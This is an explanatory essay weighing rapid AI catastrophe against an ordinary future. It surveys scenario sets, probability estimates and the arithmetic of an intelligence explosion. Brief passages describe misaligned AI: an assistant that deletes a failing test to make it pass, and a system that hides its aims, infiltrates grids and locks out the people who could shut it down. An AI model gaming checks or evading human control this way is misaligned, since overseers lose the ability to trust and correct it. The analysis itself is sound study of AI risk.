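# Would advanced AI bring rapid catastrophe or a transformed but ordinary future?

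## The futures people expect from advanced AI

In this debate, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that match or beat skilled people at most mental work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts of its arrival have moved over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. People who accept that such systems are coming still disagree about what follows. Some expect everyone to die. Others expect a slow loss of human influence, an abundance nobody can picture, or large changes through which people still work, raise children and grow old.

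Jurkovic, in *Mourning a life without AI*, thinks it more likely than not that AI will have killed everyone within 20 years, so someone who is 25 today would probably not live past 45. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk to staff at Google DeepMind, also accepts that very powerful AI is coming, but he expects the same person to face years of exhausting work while people rebuild nearly every institution around AI, then a long stretch of leisure with grandchildren to visit. He expects the world to be richer and much stranger, with many safe professional careers gone.

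People disagree about how much advanced AI would change the world, how fast, and whether the result would be good. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Someone can expect enormous change that takes a century, or quick change that leaves most people worse off.

### How much changes

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An example would be a family of systems that took over the world's office work within a generation, as machines once took over farm work. The definition depends on effects, so a system used in every workplace might qualify even though a more capable one that never left its laboratory would not.

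*Strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do virtually all the thinking, learning and adapting that top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. One such system could draft a tax appeal as well as the best barrister, then learn an unfamiliar engineering job within an hour, and do both for less than a barrister or an engineer is paid. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Chess programs are already far better than world champions at chess, and a superintelligence would be far better than physicists, generals and novelists at their work too.

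*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint paper by two groups who expect very different futures. One group expects superintelligence within a decade, and perhaps Dyson swarms, fleets of satellites that collect a star's energy. The other expects gradual, year-on-year economic growth like that brought by earlier inventions.

### How fast

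Speed has two parts: how fast the systems improve, and how fast anyone puts them to use.

The central idea about AI improvement is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. For example, a model designs and runs the experiments behind its successor, and the successor does the same job in half the time. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes capability grow faster and faster, so that a decade's progress takes a year and the next decade's worth takes a month. Recursive self-improvement can also happen without an intelligence explosion. In one future in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI agents do a large share of AI research, but with diminishing returns because computing power and good data run short.

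*Diffusion* is the process by which people and organisations adopt a technology and reorganise around it. Electricity is the usual example. Studies cited by Sarma and colleagues found that productivity gains across whole sectors of American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. People disagree about whether AI will spread as slowly. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI could manage its own adoption by doing the work of the IT department a firm would otherwise have to hire. It also gives regulation as a strong reason for delay, though regulation has set back even the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

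AI capabilities and their economic effects can advance at different speeds, so a laboratory could have superhuman systems while the economy outside looked much the same. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right.

The speed of change affects people's lives as well as the economy. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on AI and animal welfare, quotes at length a thought experiment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In it, a person in England lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences it as five years. In the first year the Spanish Armada fails, and daily life is the same in December as in January. In the fourth, railways, the telegraph, electric light and the aeroplane all arrive, and the year ends with a world war. The people who actually lived through those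 centuries mostly had time to grow up, marry and die between the upheavals, whereas the compressed version is too short even for a childhood.

### Whether the result is good

*Misaligned AI* is AI whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers and users intend. A small example is a programming assistant that deletes a failing test when told to make it pass. The AI need not be malicious. Growiec and Prettner (2025) stress in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a conflict of objectives is enough, for instance over who gets the electricity.

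*AI takeover* means AI systems gaining control of the world against the will of humanity. For example, a system might hide its aims, infiltrate power grids and armies, and then lock out the people who could switch it off. *Gradual disempowerment* has a similar result without a seizure of power. People lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. For example, a board might keep the right to overrule its AI adviser but use it less each year, until nobody is left who could judge when to use it.

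*Rapid catastrophe* means that most or all people die or permanently lose control within days to a few years. Examples would be an engineered virus that killed most of humanity in one winter, or a takeover completed in a month that left everyone alive but permanently without control.

An *ordinary future* is one in which people can still follow a recognisable life course of family, work or other roles, ageing and death, under human institutions. For example, a child born in 2035 could train as a nurse, marry, vote, bring up two children, retire and die at 95, in a country where AI does nearly all the paperwork and people still make the laws. This future need not be pleasant, since the country could be unequal or badly governed, or its people could be bored.

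### The range of outcomes

Six outcomes cover most of what people expect:

- AI stalls and stays a useful tool.
- AI spreads like electricity, remaking one industry after another over decades.
- AI transforms life but leaves it recognisable.
- Life becomes unrecognisable and good.
- People survive without power.
- People die.

*Five Worlds of AI* (Aaronson and Barak, 2023), a well-known classification, divides the possible futures a little differently. Its format comes from a 1995 paper in which the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo named five worlds that might follow from unsolved questions in mathematics. In AI-Fizzle, AI falls short of early hopes, as nuclear power did, perhaps because costs rise so steeply with reliability that people remain cheaper for most jobs. In Futurama, AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but no more. It proves hard theorems and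 does much expert work at a fraction of the cost, but people use it as a tool and feel no more inferior to it than to a car. AI-Dystopia has the same technology as Futurama, along with mass surveillance, heavy job losses and a tiny rich elite. It also removes an old defence against tyranny, which is that human subordinates can refuse an order.

The remaining two worlds have AI that improves itself without needing human data or hardware. In Singularia, it treats people as a benevolent god might. In Paperclipalypse, it is hostile or indifferent, and people die out, possibly too abruptly for a smaller disaster to come first as a warning. The name comes from a common example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an AI with thousands of desires would also be dangerous if some of them used up everything within reach and none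 included human happiness.

Aaronson and Barak present these scenarios as extreme cases, allow for mixtures, and don't assign probabilities. Some of the boundaries between scenarios are a matter of taste. When John Preskill asked where the cyborgs were, Aaronson replied that cyborg life would belong to Singularia if one regards it as heaven, AI-Dystopia if one regards it as hell, and Futurama if one regards it as neither.

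The Government Office for Science published its five scenarios in June 2026 so that officials could test policies against them. It built them from six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and cooperation between states. The scenarios are not predictions, have no likelihoods attached, and leave out anything the UK government might do in response. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. In Open Frontier, unlike Slow Burn, models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best, firms adopt AI more deeply, and attackers outpace defenders. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, and unemployment holds steady. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles, and only half of the people they replace find new work. In Take-Off,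 AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks and has picked up hidden goals in training that nobody noticed.

| Outcome | World in Aaronson and Barak | Nearest scenario from the Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls | AI-Fizzle | Slow Burn |
| AI spreads like electricity | Futurama or AI-Dystopia | Open Frontier |
| Life transformed but recognisable | Futurama or AI-Dystopia | Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy |
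| Life unrecognisable and good | Singularia | None |
| People survive without power | None | Transformation Economy, continued past 2030 |
| People die | Paperclipalypse | Take-Off, at its worst by 2040 |

The two sets of scenarios match only roughly. The British set has no equivalent of Singularia, because its only superhuman AI is misaligned. It also stops early. Even in Take-Off, people in 2030 are still protesting, job-hunting and buying luxury goods, and the possible threat to human existence appears only in a short outlook to 2040. Aaronson and Barak have no world in which people live on while AI runs things badly or indifferently. AI-Dystopia comes closest, but there other people hold the power. The British set includes this possibility after Transformation Economy, when people would probably lose more and more influence as they delegated key decisions, even if the systems stayed secure.

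Scenarios in which AI progress stalls also now assume more capable AI than they used to. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, models still struggled with basic reasoning in 2026, which proved wrong. In the more recent version, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. If progress stalled now, people would still have far more capable machines than the word "stall" suggests.

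Growiec and Prettner arrange the outcomes as a tree instead of a list, which shows what has to happen before each one. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI arrives within some set period, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned when it does, and p₄ that an AI which starts out aligned cannot have its goals corrected later. Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The left-hand term covers AI that has the wrong goals from the start, and the right-hand term covers AI whose goals go wrong later. If transformative AI never arrives, the result is more of the same. If it arrives but does not take over, growth is faster but does not explode. Abundance comes only after a takeover, with probability p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄).

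In the tree, "takeover" includes people willingly handing over decisions, which is broader than the usual sense. "Doom" includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so the formula does not distinguish between those outcomes. The ordinary future is most likely on the branch where transformative AI arrives and people keep control. Growiec and Prettner doubt that people would keep control for long, because competitors who removed slow human decision-makers would pull ahead.

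People might not know which outcome they were heading for. In Paperclipalypse, the AI may behave like a docile tool until it is ready to act, so the years beforehand would look just like Futurama.

### Two meanings of "ordinary"

A future with advanced AI could be ordinary in how the technology spreads or in how people live. *AI as Normal Technology* describes the first sense, in which AI spreads over decades through purchases, retraining, lawsuits and regulation, as earlier technologies did. Its follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, clears up confusion about this position, explaining that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In the second sense, a person's life can keep its usual shape, from school through work and family to old age and death.

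A technology can spread at an ordinary pace and still change people's lives greatly. Suppose AI helps to find a drug that stops ageing. Regulators take ten years to approve it, insurers argue over it for another ten, and poor countries wait longer still. That pace would be historically normal, yet the drug would upend retirement, inheritance and the spacing of generations. Marriage could also change considerably, even in a decade of slow economic change. Slow Burn contains a milder case than the drug. Adoption there gets the lowest score on the scale, but many young people still come to depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and lose some of their motivation to form relationships with other people.

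Some people expect AI to change the world radically but think much of present life could continue. Cowen expects AI to force people to rebuild every human institution, but still expects grandchildren. A reader commenting on *The other side of the tidal wave* goes further, arguing that a utopia under aligned AI could conserve much of what people value now, including effort towards things that matter to them. The same reader sees no stable outcome between such a utopia and near-certain death.

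There is no exact point at which a changing life stops being recognisable. Cowen mentions the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. The definition of an ordinary future requires the life course and human institutions to remain recognisable, so it includes Cowen's world but excludes a long, comfortable retirement that lasts only as long as AI rulers allow it.

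*The future will be weirder than that* argues that only two futures are plausible: AI progress slows down, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. It argues that even AI that stopped improving at the level of a person in the 99th percentile of intelligence would push unemployment close to 100% and probably end the current political and economic order.

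## The argument that an ordinary future is unlikely

The case against an ordinary future has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that outdoes people at nearly all mental work will arrive within a normal lifespan.
2. It will change the world beyond recognition.
3. The change will end either in everyone's death or in a life unlike the present one.
4. So plans that assume a life like the present one will fail.

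*Mourning a life without AI* (November 2025), by Nikola Jurkovic, follows roughly these steps. At the start of the essay, Jurkovic expects never to buy another pair of winter boots, partly because of a warm climate and partly because the world as people know it probably has less than a decade left. Jurkovic thinks AI will probably surpass human abilities this decade, and gives superintelligence about an 85% chance of arriving within the lifetimes of people alive today.

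Jurkovic uses two earlier visions of the future to show how strange the result could be. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined fast progress in medicine, cures for mental illness, world peace, and an economy to which people probably contribute nothing of value. Jurkovic reads this as a lower limit, since Amodei kept the essay tame enough for a broad audience and left out superintelligence. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human minds run the whole economy, comes closer to the strangeness Jurkovic expects. Most copies exist just long enough to do one short job, because those willing to shut down afterwards outcompete those that are not. Biological humans live on as a retired, enormously wealthy aristocracy, among wonders they cannot understand.

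Jurkovic fears extinction because nobody has a good plan for preventing it. The best available plan is a long chain of AIs in which simpler, more trusted ones oversee smarter, less trusted ones, and whoever reached superintelligence first might skip even that. A few hundred researchers work on the problem, while Jurkovic thinks a sane world would have millions. Jurkovic puts the chance of doom at about two thirds. The better possibility is a utopia in which people live for billions of years. Either way, the usual plan of school, job, children, retirement and death no longer works, which affects whether to save money or start a family.

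Michael Dickens makes a narrower claim in *The future will be weirder than that* (March 2026), written for animal-welfare campaigners. Some of them expected AI to solve the technical problems of cultivated meat (meat grown from cells), but expected farm lobbies to keep it off the market anyway. Dickens thinks these expectations are inconsistent. He argues that an AI that could do the biology could also campaign and draft policy better than any person, so nobody should assume that the politics of 2026 would continue.

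Dickens supports this with a rough calculation based on Kokotajlo's thought experiment, in which superhuman AI does 500 years of research in five. That seems like ample time to invent self-replicating machines, which must be physically possible because living things already replicate themselves. The research could take longer than five years, since some of it has to happen in sequence, or less, since the AI would be smarter than people as well as faster. A civilisation with such machines could easily produce cheap meat, and Dickens sees no plausible way for factory farming to persist in it.

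The only alternative Dickens allows is a slowdown, which could happen because AI reaches a natural limit or because people decide to stop building more capable systems until they know how to make them safe. Someone confident of a slowdown could therefore agree with Dickens about what very capable AI would do and still expect an ordinary life.

### Arrival and what follows it

The chance of an ordinary future depends on whether transformative AI arrives and on what happens if it does:

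P(ordinary) = P(no transformative AI by the date) + P(transformative AI) × P(ordinary given transformative AI)

"The date" is whichever date the person cares about, which might be 2085 for someone who is 25 now. The formula assumes that life stays ordinary if transformative AI never comes, so it ignores nuclear war and every other way normal life could end.

Here are three illustrative cases:

| P(transformative AI) | P(ordinary given transformative AI) | Calculation | P(ordinary) |
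|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.15 + 0.0425 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 + 0.0005 | 0.99 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.15 + 0.51 | 0.66 |

The people who get 0.19 and 0.99 agree about what transformative AI would do to daily life and disagree only about whether it will come in time to affect them. The people who get 0.19 and 0.66 agree that it is coming but disagree about whether anyone could still lead a recognisable life afterwards. An argument about extinction therefore won't persuade someone who doubts that AI will arrive in time, and someone who already accepts that it's coming but expects people to cope won't be persuaded by a chart of AI progress.

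In the comments on *Mourning a life without AI*, one commenter told Jurkovic that raising a family in a fairly normal way was still more than 90% likely, and added that parents had always brought up children for a world unlike their own. The two seemed to be arguing about how to live with change, but further down the commenter gave very rough estimates of a 1% chance of superintelligence within 20 years and a 5% chance that it would kill everyone within a century of its creation. Another reader was annoyed that these numbers had not come first, and compared the exchange to a medieval Norwegian worrying about the plague and being told that every generation has its worries by someone who turns out not to believe in the plague. Others pointed out that the commenter had said from the start that Jurkovic was overconfident about both superintelligence and extinction.

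A 1% chance is a very low estimate, given how much nearer forecasts of AGI have moved. It is also an estimate for superintelligence, while the formula uses transformative AI, which is a lower bar. The commenter expects AI to keep improving, and someone with that view might well expect as much change as the Industrial Revolution brought, even without superintelligence. They should then raise the chance of arrival, but probably also the chance that life stays ordinary afterwards, because AI that falls short of superintelligence would be easier to live with. If those chances are 0.5 and 0.8, the formula gives a 0.90 chance of an ordinary future.

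By the same formula, the chance that the future is not ordinary is the chance of transformative AI multiplied by the chance that it ends ordinary life, so Jurkovic's conclusion requires both to be high. If the chance of arrival is 0.85, an ordinary future is less likely than not only if its probability given transformative AI is below about 0.41. Jurkovic's estimate of the risk of death is enough to meet that condition. If the two-thirds chance of doom assumes that superintelligence arrives, the overall chance of doom is 0.85 × 0.67, or about 0.57. If it doesn't, the overall chance is two-thirds. Jurkovic therefore hardly needs the premise that the surviving world would be unrecognisable. For someone who puts the risk of death at 5%, the conclusion depends almost entirely on that premise.

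Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes a position between Jurkovic's and the commenter's. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 75% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2045. He then gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war. If AIs that want to eliminate humanity succeed, the chance of either disaster is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44. The remaining 56% includes both ordinary futures and wonderful, unrecognisable ones, which Alexander doesn't estimate separately. Since he expects economic growth to go "vertical" around 2040, the ordinary share may be small.

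### Older arguments about the long run

The idea that present life cannot last is older than today's AI systems. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Bostrom calls a condition posthuman if it involves at least one very large change, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering becoming rare.

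Bostrom doubts that civilisation could settle on a plateau below a posthuman condition, because something would have to permanently stop technology from advancing further. The laws of physics don't seem to forbid a posthuman condition. Technical difficulty would only delay it, unless some barrier blocked every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. People could choose to stop, but the choice would have to bind every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. The surveillance or mind control used to enforce it might change human life so much that the result would count as posthuman anyway.

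Recurrent collapse needs an even finer balance, because each disaster must be bad enough to bring down an advanced civilisation but not bad enough to wipe out the species, and no recovery can go far enough to escape the cycle. Bostrom argues that over a long enough period, humanity will almost certainly either go extinct or escape the cycle. A plateau is slightly easier to sustain, since a very stable political system with strong surveillance might preserve itself for a long time.

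Bostrom's definition of the human condition covers much more than an ordinary future, since it includes a civilisation that has fallen back to subsistence farming. A world where psychological suffering had become rare would count as posthuman, but people there might still train for jobs, marry and grow old. So even a convincing argument that humanity will become posthuman would not establish how much of the usual life course would disappear.

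Tim Urban popularised a starker version of the idea in an essay on Wait But Why (2015). He pictured each species wobbling along a balance beam. Some 99.9% of species have already fallen off one side into extinction, and none has ever come back. Urban took from Bostrom the idea that a species could also fall off the other side and become permanently safe from extinction. Both outcomes are "attractor states", which are easy to fall into and hard or impossible to leave. No species on Earth has yet been intelligent enough to reach the safe side, but superintelligence would make that possible. Urban thought its impact would probably knock humanity off the beam in one direction or the other.

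Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, reached a similar conclusion from economic growth. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles roughly every 35 years. That feels normal to people who have known nothing else, but after 8,200 years the economy would be around 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

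Some readers objected that growth need not use more and more material, because creative people can keep making life better with the same resources. Karnofsky addressed this objection in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He had already granted in the original piece that technology might somehow pack whole civilisations into an atom, but only through a transformation of society far beyond anything in history, which would also end business as usual.

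Energy use runs into limits sooner. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* argued that if energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match the output of all the stars in the Milky Way combined within 2,500 years. Waste heat alone would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source. It concluded that physical growth would have to end within a century or two.

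Karnofsky sees three ways for steady growth to end: stagnation, an explosion of much faster growth, or collapse. Even the explosion would be brief, because an economy that doubled every year would hit the same limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20. But stagnation is compatible with an ordinary future. For most of history, economies grew too slowly for anyone to notice, and people still worked, married and brought up children.

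### Why the long-run arguments give no date

Bostrom and Karnofsky argue persuasively that the present arrangement cannot last forever. But a long-run argument can be correct without helping people make plans, because they need to know whether the arrangement will last another 60 years. If the present human condition had a 1% chance of ending in any given century, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries and about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000, but a 99% chance of lasting through the next century.

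Karnofsky's argument about atoms also doesn't show that growth will stop this century. If growth has to stop within 82 centuries, and nothing singles out one century over another, the chance that it stops in this one is about 1.2%. Karnofsky's separate reason for singling out this century is that growth has sped up over thousands of years. When the researcher David Roodman fitted a curve to that history and extended it, the curve reached infinity this century, which Karnofsky takes to mean that growth would become as fast as physical limits allow. But Karnofsky notes that people still dispute whether Roodman chose the right kind of curve, and growth has been fairly steady over the past few generations.

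Bostrom pointed out that the claim that a leap into posthumanity will be sudden is "quite distinct" from the claim that it will happen soon, although people who believe the first usually believe the second. The mathematician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected one within 30 years. Both dates have passed. Their mistakes don't refute the idea of an intelligence explosion, and forecasters can now estimate a date from evidence Good and Vinge lacked about how quickly general-purpose AI systems improve.

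Urban's date also came from outside the balance-beam argument. Wait But Why reported a 2013 survey in which the median AI expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. The experts put the chance of a jump from there to superintelligence at 10% within two years and 75% within 30. Urban guessed that they would have given even odds of a jump within 20 years, and added that to 2040 to get 2060. If the experts were wrong about 2040, Urban's date would change but the balance-beam argument would not.

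### The outcomes in between

An obvious objection is that the argument presents a false dilemma, offering two outcomes when there are more. Whether this is fair depends on what counts as "a life unlike the present one". If the phrase covers every future that people survive but would not call ordinary, the premise excludes only the ordinary future. But then the premise amounts to saying that the ordinary future won't happen, and the argument depends entirely on the claim that the world will change beyond recognition.

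If the phrase means utopia, the list is too short. A commenter on *Mourning a life without AI* objected that it leaves out a dystopia lasting billions of years. It also leaves out a world where people live on comfortably but have little power. Jurkovic compares the situation to a button with a 60% chance of bringing death and a 15% chance of bringing utopia, but doesn't describe the other 25%.

The possibility of extreme outcomes doesn't make an ordinary future unlikely, just as the possibility that a train will crash or arrive early doesn't make it unlikely to arrive on time. To show that an ordinary future is unlikely, someone has to show that the outcomes between the extremes are improbable, and a few people have tried.

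Dickens makes the most direct attempt, arguing that AI general enough to transform technology would transform everything else as well. A commenter called titotal replied that Dickens was assuming superintelligence would soon deliver every technology anyone had ever proposed. titotal suggested that someone in 1965 would be baffled by a future with immensely powerful computers in people's pockets and no human spaceflight beyond the Moon. Dickens answered that it is reasonable to find AI too unpredictable to plan around, but that people who think so shouldn't then predict which problems it will solve and which laws it will leave unchanged. That is a good answer to the campaigners, but it also counts against Dickens, because if the effects of AGI are so hard to predict, nobody can be very sure that there is no middle ground.

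Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West agree with Dickens that people underrate how strange the future will be, but they draw a more cautious conclusion. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, they argue that this strangeness makes it harder to predict the long-run effects of anything people do now. They would value most projects aimed at long-run effects at roughly zero unless there was a specific reason to think the benefits would last. Their reasoning supports wide uncertainty about family life after transformative AI, and that uncertainty is a poor basis for giving an ordinary future a 5% probability.

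Human preferences are another reason to take the middle seriously. Hazo, another commenter on *The future will be weirder than that*, accepted that the world could get very weird but pointed out that if AI is aligned, people will still be around. Many people now want their meat to come from animals kept outdoors and find cultivated meat disgusting. Advanced technology could strengthen such tastes, as well as the desire to have children or live near one's parents. People don't give these things up just because a machine offers something more efficient. But their preferences will only keep the future familiar if they have enough power to get what they want.

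Urban's balance beam could also support the claim that the middle is improbable, because it implies that the middle is unstable. But an unstable period that is short in the history of a species can last longer than most careers. Alexander, who expects fast progress, still gives a 25% chance that more than 50 years will pass between AI that can do most knowledge work and AI that could pack a century of technological progress into one year.

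Wait But Why also cited expert opinion from the same 2013 survey. On average, the experts gave a 52% chance that human-level AI would turn out well or extremely well, a 31% chance that it would turn out badly or extremely badly, and only a 17% chance that the result would be roughly neutral. Urban concluded that they expected AI to be a huge deal. But a good outcome can also be an ordinary one, such as a world with better medicine and a shorter working week, so some of the 52% should count toward an ordinary future.

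The world can change far more than the lives of the people in it. Even in Hanson's world of short-lived software workers, which Jurkovic uses to show how strange things could get, the biological humans are rich and retired. They might still fall in love, bring up children and bury their parents, though they could not follow the economy around them. Their lives would not count as ordinary if human institutions no longer governed them, and they survive largely because the software workers go on respecting property rights. How long people could live that way would depend partly on how soon something much more capable than those workers appeared.

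## Would AI that does AI research speed progress up sharply?

How soon much more capable systems appear depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for recursive self-improvement was that designing machines is a mental task, so a machine that beat people at every mental task would also beat them at designing its successor. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Good as writing that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

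Good pictured a single machine, but in 2026 the loop runs through companies with huge numbers of chips. Their staff use AI agents to write code, run experiments and prepare training data, and the results make the next model more capable or cheaper to run. The same chips can then run more or better agents, which amounts to hiring more researchers, who improve the software again. This doesn't require building factories or power stations, so the loop could run much faster than the rest of the economy.

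AI already speeds up part of AI research. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. In a note published by the evaluation group METR in July, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents alone had probably made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

### The arithmetic of the loop

Better AI software provides more research labour, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up if research labour grows faster than the work each improvement takes.

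Let A be the level of software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do. Suppose that AI does all the research, so research labour is proportional to A, and that the work needed for each doubling of A grows in proportion to A^β. Then

growth rate of A = k × A^(1−β)

where k sets the starting speed. Researchers usually describe the result with r = 1/β, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

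With r = 2, the next doubling takes about 1.41 times as much work, but there are twice as many workers, so it takes 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.5, it takes four times as much work, so twice as many workers need twice as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 3.3 years |
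| 1.2 | 1 year | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,023 years |

At r = 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. The equation must stop holding before then, since even perfect software needs some computation to do a task. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over six years instead of ten, which is much less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests.

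The starting speed also matters. If the first doubling took a month, every time in the table would be a twelfth as long. Even at r = 1, where progress doesn't accelerate, there would be a thousandfold improvement in ten months.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025), of the research group Forethought, estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from historical data on fields such as computer vision and adjusted by judgement. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, r has about a 58% chance of being above 1. If r is 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and the loop would soon die out.

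They also assumed that handing all the research to AI would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, and that r would fall as software approached its limits. After running the calculation many times with different values, they gave about a 60% chance that the loop would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

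### Whether chips would hold the loop back

The equation above counts only labour, but AI researchers also need computing power ("compute") to test their ideas. Suppose research output depends on labour L and compute C like this:

output = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

If labour and compute both start at 1, output is 1. With compute unchanged, doubling labour raises output to 1.33, multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.82, and multiplying it by a hundred raises output to 1.98. Even unlimited labour only doubles output, because all the researchers have to share the same chips.

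Output has a ceiling in this formula because labour substitutes poorly for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 here. The scarce input sets a ceiling only when the elasticity is below 1. In a similar formula with an elasticity of 2, a hundred times the labour would raise output about 30-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their simplest version gave 2.58, which would mean labour can replace chips fairly easily. When they accounted for full-scale experiments becoming more expensive as the best models grow, the estimate fell to roughly zero, which would make the bottleneck almost total.

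The data cover only four companies, so neither number is very reliable. But their disagreement does show that the answer depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a technique that works on a small model usually works on a big one, a laboratory can run thousands of small tests, and extra researchers are very useful. If many techniques fail at full scale, the researchers have to wait for the big training runs. More efficient software helps in both cases by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, but that saving disappears if models grow just as quickly.

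Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, finds a similar limit using simulations. In them, an agent looks for improvements by testing hypotheses, and its intelligence is its chance of picking the best hypothesis instead of a random one. Each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis can therefore work at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time. In a simulated physical domain, where each test took 100 times as long as in a digital one, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital domain.

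Luuk accepts that this constraint applies much less to purely digital work, and AI research is digital. But a training run that lasts for weeks is still a slow test. The simulation's weakness is that it fixes the length of a test, whereas a good researcher often makes progress by thinking of a quicker one.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody had given good reasons to expect intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate. One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. In the standard example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

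Even diminishing returns this severe can be too weak to stop a self-improvement loop. Over roughly the four decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. That corresponds to an r of about 5. If better chips had supplied proportionally more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated steeply. AI software might have a much lower r than chips, though, and Forethought's range extends well below 1.

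Thorstad also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has tended to add a similar number of rating points. But the chess rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means an expected score about ten times the opponent's, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise by that measure. Intelligence has no natural unit, so we can't settle the matter from the shape of such a curve. It is more useful to ask how much research a system can do.

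Thorstad's remaining objections are that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part and that no computer can use unlimited energy or space. Physical limits mean that an explosion must end, but it could end far above human ability. The bottleneck objection is stronger, because a shortage of compute could stop the acceleration early, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests that it might.

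Thorstad added that such a striking claim needs strong evidence, and that its supporters had not supplied it. At the time there were few measurements of how much AI was speeding up AI research, but there are now several.

### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

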